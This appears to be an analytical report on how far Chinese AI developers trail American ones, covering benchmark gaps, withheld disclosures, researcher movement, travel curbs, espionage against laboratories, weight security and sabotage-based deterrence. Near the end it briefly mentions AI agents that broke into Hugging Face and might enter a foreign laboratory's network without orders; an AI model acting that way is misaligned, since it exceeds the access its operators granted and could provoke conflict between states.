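CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

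CAISI's most recent evaluation of a new Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was made jointly with its British counterpart and does not estimate the lag in months. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of 41 real software flaws, K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for about 20.

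The measured lags for 2026 run from about three to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that chip rental limits and safeguards against distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

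### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. The table shows CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's own results suggest are about equally capable.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
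| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro keeps up in mathematics and science but falls well behind on both benchmarks with unpublished questions. It may have seen the public benchmarks' questions, or many like them, during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the public cyber benchmark. It may be weaker at long practical tasks. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

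*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across many models, with public benchmarks underestimating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself.

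Easy benchmarks make models look closer than they are. Bloomberg Intelligence said in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on LiveBench with Anthropic's 83.4. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made 14% more mistakes. Neither percentage measures the gap in months.

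The trend depends on the measure too. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows the American lead growing, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But its 2026 comparison matches Chinese models with American ones from February or earlier, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances UK AISI had ever measured. A short lag behind February's models doesn't show how long Chinese developers will take to match those advances.

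An analyst also can't compare scores from different versions of an index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November. The later score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, not because Chinese models had become worse.

### What a release leaves out

A release proves that a developer had a model at least that capable by the release date. The developer may have finished the model months earlier, and may have a better one that it hasn't released. If American laboratories release models four months after finishing them and Chinese laboratories release theirs after one month, a six-month Chinese lag in releases means a nine-month lag in finished models.

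Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much a release can leave out. Anthropic initially limited it to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. CAISI later tested it alongside Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public. The first benchmark tests writing software exploits, and its figures are shares of the available points.

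| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (public) | Mythos Preview (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21% | 38% | 57% |
| PortBench (software) | 42% | 61% | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 91% | 93% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 17 points below Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.8, and 36 points below the company's restricted model. A foreign analyst who could test only Opus 4.8 would have underestimated Anthropic's lead by about half. The science benchmark would have shown almost no difference between the three models.

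OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other cyber benchmark, so anyone tracking all the American companies would have had a better idea of what was possible. But CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. An outsider using the public version of GPT-5.5 would run into refusals and measure less cyber ability than the model has.

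It is not publicly known whether any Chinese laboratory has a restricted model that far ahead of its released ones. The lags in this section compare models that developers chose to show or that American companies let the US government test.

### When papers stop appearing

The topics a rival stops publishing on can also be evidence. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh to see how others had responded. He found no response and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

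Flerov was right, since American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940. His inference was good because fission had been among the busiest topics in physics, and many scientists at different universities had stopped publishing on it at about the same time. But the war could also have explained the silence, since it had drawn many physicists into other work, such as radar.

AI companies can have many innocent reasons for withholding details or ceasing to publish. A company may not want competitors to copy a method. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. A Chinese company that names restricted chips, or describes training data taken from an American model, could invite sanctions. A company preparing to sell shares may let its lawyers decide what to publish. A training run may also have failed,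 or the researcher who wrote the papers may have left.

Silence from one company is weak evidence of a secret program. The evidence would be stronger if several competing laboratories stopped publishing on the same narrow subject within a few months of each other, while their researchers stayed in their jobs and kept publishing on other subjects.

Chinese developers showed some signs of disclosing less in 2026. Epoch AI identifies Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, from February, as a hosted version of a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. It lists the successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as an online service, with no size. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so this change was not sudden. Nvidia's page for Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data as "undisclosed".

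DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meituan published the weights of major models in 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of its launch. Developers seem to be withholding details of how they trained their models more often than the weights.

Without a token count, outsiders can estimate the training compute of Moonshot's K3 much less precisely, even though they know it has 104 billion active parameters. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat, and got about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used anywhere from 15 to 60 trillion, the true figure could be between 0.9 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

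## What staff and hiring reveal

A technical report lists its authors, and an analyst can look up where they studied and worked. Job advertisements, conference programs, patents and travel rules also give clues about a laboratory's staff, but most of these clues arrive late.

| Evidence | What it can indicate | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists | Rough size of a project and who leads it | On publication, often months after people joined |
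| Career histories | Specialisms a laboratory has gained | Within days for famous researchers, often a year or more for others |
| Job advertisements | New projects, planned hardware | Often before the work starts |
| Conference papers and attendance | Research topics, who is recruiting | Months after the research |
| Patents | Specialisms, inventors' names | Usually 18 months after filing |
| Returnees | Experience gained in foreign laboratories | Within days for famous people, years for national trends |
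| Travel limits | Whom the government considers important | When someone tells a journalist |

### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, examines the 223 people named on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a database of research papers that records authors' institutions and citations. It had profiles for 211 of them and listed institutions for 201.

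Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train world-class AI researchers without sending them abroad.

The 22 people without a known institution don't change this result much. Depending on their histories, the share with purely Chinese careers could be from 50% to 60%.

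Mistaken identity may be a bigger problem, since many Chinese researchers share a name. The study links DeepSeek's authors to American institutions including Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are surprising employers for people who build language models. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with namesakes in medicine. This would make DeepSeek's staff look more international and more widely cited than they are. OpenAlex can also understate their foreign ties, because it can miss a degree from a foreign university if the student published nothing there.

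Author lists also exaggerate the size of a research team. Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 report, 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 194 contributors, only 18 of them as core contributors. Zegart and Johnston identify a "Key Team" of 31 people who worked on all five of the DeepSeek papers they studied. They treat these papers as all of DeepSeek's public research, but the company had published others, including DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-VL, so the study may miss specialists in mathematics and vision.

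In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known institutions (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers. The small drop from 55% means little because 85 authors now had no known institution, so the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

The update also found 31 people who had worked on all seven papers. They should be the same 31 who had worked on the first five, since anyone on all seven was also on those. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10, even though the first study had no institution for three of them. A revision of the database explains this drop better than four people taking foreign posts while still working on DeepSeek's papers.

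The 356 authors are everyone who has appeared on any of the papers, including people who have since left. New staff can also be missing from the data for a long time. Someone who joined DeepSeek just after it published R1 in January 2025 might not have appeared until the V3.2 paper in December.

### Conferences and patents

The newest national figures come from the December 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. For Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 authors with papers there, about 40% of the total. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Ma and Yang's figures on where these authors work, and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports their figures on where the authors studied.

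The Economist did a similar analysis of the same conference, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. La Nación reprinted it in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

| Share of authors | Carnegie, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 | The Economist, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Have a first degree from China | 46% | 57% | 50% |
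| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Carnegie's first three figures for 2025 are all higher than The Economist's, which could happen if Carnegie left out authors whose histories it couldn't establish. In both analyses, China has overtaken the United States, and about two-thirds of researchers with Chinese first degrees now work in China.

These shares probably overstate China's position in frontier AI. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. The figures are also slow to appear. Carnegie published its analysis nine months after the conference.

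Conference attendance can show which companies are hiring. KrASIA reports that Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025 to recruit Chinese researchers who might return home.

Absence from a conference is harder to interpret. In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS announced rules that would have excluded many Chinese companies under American sanctions, then reversed them four days later and apologized. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Chinese professional bodies nevertheless withdrew travel funding and called for a boycott. If fewer Chinese researchers take part in the 2026 conference, the boycott would be a more likely explanation than researchers moving to secret work.

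Patents can reveal what a company specialises in. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese patent for software that predicts how much computing power each service in a cluster will need. The patent shows that its inventors worked on managing clusters, but not how many chips they had. Most AI patents are first cited two to three years after publication, so an analyst who used citations to identify the important ones would usually have to wait at least three and a half years from filing. Even after ten years, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

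### Movement between the two countries

China's growing share comes more from researchers staying in China than from a mass return from America. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions and published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

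Those ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so even a few returnees can have a large effect. The sample also leaves out anyone who arrived in America after 2019. The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but the full report measures arrivals minus departures. Some of the fall could therefore come from more people leaving. The data also exclude researchers in China and can't show how many people moved between the two countries.

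China still attracts few foreign AI researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way.

News that a famous researcher has changed jobs appears much sooner than these statistics. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent. Axios (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. A rival government could learn of such moves within days and reasonably guess which laboratory had gained expertise, but it might wait a year or more to see the effect on a published model.

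### What a job advertisement supports

Suppose a Chinese laboratory advertises for engineers who have worked with Huawei's Ascend chips. This suggests that it uses Ascends or plans to. If 70% of laboratories that use or plan to use Ascends would post the advertisement, and 10% of other laboratories would, the advertisement is seven times as likely to come from a laboratory in the first group. An analyst who started with even odds would end up 88% confident. These percentages are invented, but the inference would still hold if they changed by a fairly large amount.

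Inferring that the laboratory will pretrain a frontier model on Ascends would be much riskier. A company that only wants to serve customers on the chips also needs Ascend engineers, and DeepSeek's reported plan to use 160,000 of them for inference could produce this advertisement. If 90% of laboratories planning to pretrain on Ascends would post it, and 60% of those planning only inference would, the advertisement is only 1.5 times as likely under the first plan. An analyst who began with a 20% probability of pretraining should raise it only to 27%.

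The laboratory may also be replacing someone who left, testing Ascend chips in case it loses access to Nvidia's, or trying to please officials who want companies to buy Chinese hardware. Some advertisements stay online for months after a company has filled or abandoned the post.

The most useful second observation would be one that is common in pretraining but rare in inference, such as the same laboratory advertising for an engineer to keep one training job running across thousands of Ascends when some of them fail. An advertisement that stressed fast responses to users would point towards inference. A large delivery of Ascends would show that the plans were real, but not whether they were for pretraining or inference. A technical report giving the chip-hours spent on pretraining could settle that, but only after the run had finished.

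The lack of a job advertisement proves little, because laboratories can recruit privately or borrow staff from a supplier. Huawei's engineers, for example, helped DeepSeek with its attempt to train R2.

### Travel restrictions

Beijing has tightened travel controls on AI staff in several steps. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, citing data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not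 just by seniority or employer.

In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Separately, published rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

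One plausible motive is to protect secrets, since researchers abroad could reveal unpublished methods in conversation or lose control of their devices. Chinese researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronics or those of people they knew.

Beijing may also fear that foreign companies or intelligence services will recruit its best people. Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing later ordered the purchase undone. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected with that deal. The rules for families fit a fear of recruitment better than a concern for secrecy, because most spouses and children know no technical secrets, but researchers are less likely to emigrate without their family.

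The restrictions could also be an extension of ordinary political control to private companies that have become important. China has long limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, and The Business Times reports that those limits affect their families too. The evidence doesn't exclude any of these motives, and Beijing could have all three.

A state can restrict its AI researchers' travel for reasons that don't involve a secret project. The restrictions would be better evidence of one if officials stopped most of a single team from traveling at about the same time, especially if the team also stopped publishing. But the list of restricted people isn't public. The restrictions also make conference attendance less informative, since a researcher may now miss a conference because officials refused permission.

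### Why headcount is a poor measure

China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to figures from the data company Digital Science cited in La Nación. But 47% of them are students, compared with 30% in the West. American organizations still produced more notable models than Chinese ones in 2025, 59 to 35 by Stanford HAI's count.

A few people may make most of a laboratory's important design decisions. If DeepSeek hired 100 more people to label data, its author list would grow by half without making it better at designing models. Losing five of R1's 18 core contributors could matter far more, though it would barely change the number of authors.

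Headcount becomes even less informative when AI systems do part of the research, such as writing code and running experiments. If they do a share a of the work and people do the rest, then:

equivalent staff = human staff / (1 − a)

A laboratory with 200 researchers whose AI systems do half the work gets as much done as 400 researchers would without them. If the systems do 80%, it gets as much done as 1,000 would. An analyst who knew the exact headcount but assumed 50% when the true share was 80% would underestimate the laboratory's research capacity by a factor of 2.5.

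The formula is optimistic because it assumes that people can always keep up with the AI systems' output and that there is enough compute for all the experiments. The systems also run on chips, so research capacity comes to depend more on compute and on the quality of unreleased models. A hiring freeze could then mean that a laboratory is short of money or that its AI systems now do the work of the people it would have hired.

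## Espionage as a source, and its risk of escalation

A laboratory knows how much of its research its AI systems do but doesn't have to publish the figure. A foreign government that wants it has to get it secretly, from a staff member, intercepted messages or the laboratory's computers.

### What only secret sources can answer

Espionage is most useful where other evidence is weakest. Internal test results would show what an unreleased model can do, months before outsiders can test it. Training logs and research notes would show why a developer gets more capability than its compute suggests. Budgets and schedules would show which model the developer plans to train next, and on which chips.

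Secret sources can also reveal what a site is for. An internal schedule would probably settle whether DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia was really for inference, though the company could later change its plans. A human source might point to a site too small or too well disguised for a satellite search to find.

Secret evidence can be wrong too. An engineer may know only one project, or exaggerate to please whoever is paying. A rival that suspects a leak can plant false documents. A stolen test score, like a published one, depends on how the laboratory ran the test.

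### Learning, stealing and preparing sabotage

A government can spy on a laboratory to learn about its program, to steal from it, or to prepare to damage it. If the government copies internal test results, it learns how strong its rival is. If it copies a model's weights or training methods and passes them to its own developers, it also strengthens its own program.

Stolen weights give the thief a model's capability without the compute needed to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. After a theft, an estimate based on the thief's own chips would be far too low for the capability of its best model, but still a fair guide to how many copies the thief could run.

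Stolen methods can also help with later models. If methods become three times as efficient each year, stealing methods one year more advanced than its own would help a developer as much as tripling its compute. The real gain could be smaller, because some methods only help in large training runs.

An intruder preparing for sabotage gains access that it could later use to corrupt a model or shut down a cluster. The intruder might not copy or damage anything for years.

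Governments have sometimes tried to separate commercial theft from ordinary espionage. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage. The distinction is hard to apply to AI because the same training methods can improve a commercial chatbot and a military system.

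### The public record

The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, their networking and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

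A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for China's benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found insufficient evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent program until later in 2023.

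Ding's trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

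This case shows that an employee could remove files for almost a year, but an analyst shouldn't count it as proven Chinese state espionage. The files he took would mainly help a company build a large cluster and run it efficiently, and would be less useful for designing a better model.

Hackers have also broken into AI and chip companies. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a group linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of the chipmaker NXP. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

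The United States spies on Chinese technology companies too. Documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden and published by newspapers in 2014 show that the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Huawei's network. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links with the Chinese military and to spy on Huawei's customers through its equipment. In 2023, China's Ministry of State Security accused the United States of hacking Huawei. In October 2025, it accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied this.

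Both sides have issued warnings specifically about AI. Beijing reportedly cited technology theft in travel advice to AI executives in March 2025. That November, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The September 2026 advisory from American security agencies concerned distillation, which usually doesn't involve breaking into a laboratory.

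These cases are a poor sample of actual espionage. American prosecutors charge people with stealing for Chinese companies, so those allegations appear in court records. American operations in China mostly become public through leaks or Chinese accusations, which usually come with little evidence that outsiders can check. Undetected operations don't appear at all. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

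Figures on the scale of hacking also suggest the known cases are a small fraction of the total. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and testimony by a former FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Neither figure measures how many operations targeted AI, and the American one is 15 years old.

### How well laboratories guard their secrets

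For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into a building. The study defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a laboratory's defenses could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
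| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | Leading state agencies in their top-priority operations |

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. It also found that frontier laboratories had not fully adopted several more urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights.

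No public audit assigns the laboratories to these levels. In a talk titled *Security*, the AI security specialist Lisa Thiergart guessed that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that this was her own estimate. If she is right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal the weights of most American frontier models.

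Training methods are even harder to protect. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so a laboratory can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but an engineer can remember an important method and describe it in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to methods. Experts consulted for the paper rated human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Protecting methods against leading states could require isolated workplaces, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which would also slow research.

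As multipliercg points out in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight, so American spies have less reason to steal Chinese weights. The spies' main targets would be unreleased models, training data and plans. It is not publicly known how well Chinese laboratories protect these.

### Why an intrusion is hard to interpret

Spying can also make a conflict more likely. International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself threaten another, which then responds in kind. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to hacking.

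A state that wants the option of attacking a computer network in wartime usually has to break into it well in advance, to study it and develop the right tools. A state that only wants to defend itself may also break into a rival's network, to learn what the rival is planning. Snowden's documents show that the NSA did this to Chinese hackers and discovered their past victims and future targets. A victim who finds an intruder often can't tell which purpose the intruder has, because both require similar access.

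An intruder's purpose can also change from spying to sabotage. In 2010, Google announced that it had been hacked and traced the attack to China. According to press reports cited by RAND, the hackers could have altered Google's source code as well as copied it. Someone who can reach an AI laboratory's model weights to copy them may also be able to tamper with them.

Even a spy with no hostile plans can cause damage by accident. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan recalled Snowden's claim that an American espionage attempt had accidentally cut Syria off from the internet in 2012. Buchanan wasn't sure the story was true, but he thought the possibility of such accidents made any intrusion seem more threatening.

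A victim can interpret an intrusion as more than espionage. In their complaint about the country's time service, Chinese authorities said that the NSA had not only stolen data but also tried to prepare the means to disrupt the timing system. They may have been right, or they may have mistaken espionage for preparation for an attack.

### Why governments usually tolerate spying

The historical record is more reassuring than Buchanan's argument. Jon Lindsay, a reviewer in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), points out that states hit by hacking have usually done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. He cites war games in which American officials avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective.

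Lindsay also argues that an intruder has good reason not to turn spying into sabotage. A failed attack would reveal the intruder's methods and cut off its supply of information. An intruder caught only collecting information also loses its access, but doesn't necessarily signal hostile intent.

Spying can calm a rivalry. In 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers from 50–100 to 10–25, mainly because of new satellite photographs. A spy could do something similar for AI by confirming that a huge data center was for inference, or that a feared training run had failed. But a spy could also cause alarm, for example by discovering an unreleased model far ahead of anything public.

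The strongest reason to doubt Lindsay's reassurance is that his evidence comes from cases in which most governments didn't believe their survival was at stake. He notes Buchanan himself expects the greatest danger only when an intrusion affects vital systems during a crisis. If leaders came to believe one training run could decide the balance of power, a laboratory's cluster might become one of those vital systems.

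### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think leaders will come to see AI this way. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to produce it. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so each state would expect its own bid for dominance to fail and hold back.

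The proposal relies on espionage, since a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. The state has to know roughly how advanced the project is, where it is running and, after any sabotage, whether it has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues place spying at the bottom of a ladder of escalation, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. They also want rivals to be more open with each other, which would reduce the need to guess.

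Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster that would have drawn only about 2 megawatts, so a state watching for large sites could miss an important advance in methods. It could also mistake a large inference site for a dangerous training project and sabotage it.

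The states would also need to know what would trigger an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that such a red line has to be clearly communicated, possible to monitor, and tied to the activity the states want to prevent. Suppose two rivals treated any training run above 10^27 FLOP as a trigger. Outsiders could at least estimate whether a run was that large. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP could produce an equally capable model a year later without crossing the line. A limit on capability, such as an advanced level of hacking skill, wouldn't have this problem, but checking it would require access to unreleased models.

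The same paper points out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. In RAND's terms, that probably means SL3 or SL4. If laboratories reached SL5, deterrence could fail because rivals would no longer know when to act. Human sources might still provide some information, since methods and plans are harder to protect than weights.

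MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether the threat is credible, because sabotage might not delay a project for long. A developer could restore a saved copy of its model and continue training, so the attacker would have risked retaliation for a short delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary.

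*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the practical question is how to make those threats less dangerous. That is a reasonable defense of planning for sabotage, but it doesn't show that states could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work.

Other proposals depend less on accurate intelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient to reduce the advantage of being first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack on the basis of an uncertain estimate.

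### When a spy is caught and nobody is talking

A government that discovers a spy or intruder has to decide how dangerous the operation was. Buchanan writes that the decision depends partly on how much it trusts the other state. The same evidence can seem much more alarming when relations are bad. As an invented example, suppose investigators find an intruder in a laboratory's training cluster, where 90% of sabotage operations but only 60% of spying operations would go. The location multiplies the odds of sabotage rather than spying by 1.5. Officials who had put the probability of sabotage at 10% should raise it to 14%, while officials who had started at 40% because relations had broken down should raise it to 50%.

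The end of a dialogue can increase this initial suspicion. It also removes other ways of learning about the rival's program, such as official declarations or joint tests. Both governments then have more reason to spy, and each additional operation is another chance of being caught.

A government caught spying could promise to withdraw, explain an accident, or say privately that it hadn't prepared an attack. The victim could check part of the explanation against its own records, for example by seeing whether the intruder had changed anything or only read files. Talking wouldn't resolve every case, because the government may deny the spying.

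A communication channel between rival states would be especially useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face entered a Chinese laboratory's network, investigators there could easily mistake the intrusion for an American operation. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could help if it covers such cases.

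Human spies carry a lower risk of this kind of misunderstanding when they only report what they know. Governments have long experience of arresting, expelling and exchanging spies, and an analyst who passes on test results usually can't damage a cluster. A government would be more worried to discover that a spy was an engineer with access to the weights. A government that hacks only for information can reduce the danger by staying out of the systems that control a data center's power and cooling, which reveal little about the models.

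## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

Satellite photographs, court records and spies' reports rarely answer the same question, and they can point in different directions. An analyst has to decide how far each piece of evidence should change the estimate. The earlier examples of a job advertisement and a network intruder used a rule that works for any kind of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

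The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

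### What an empty search is worth

The rule also applies when a search finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The analyst searches satellite images, electricity records and the sales records of data center equipment suppliers. Each search would miss such a cluster two-thirds of the time, so if their errors are independent, all three would miss it about 30% of the time. If there is no cluster, the searches have a 95% chance of finding nothing suspicious.

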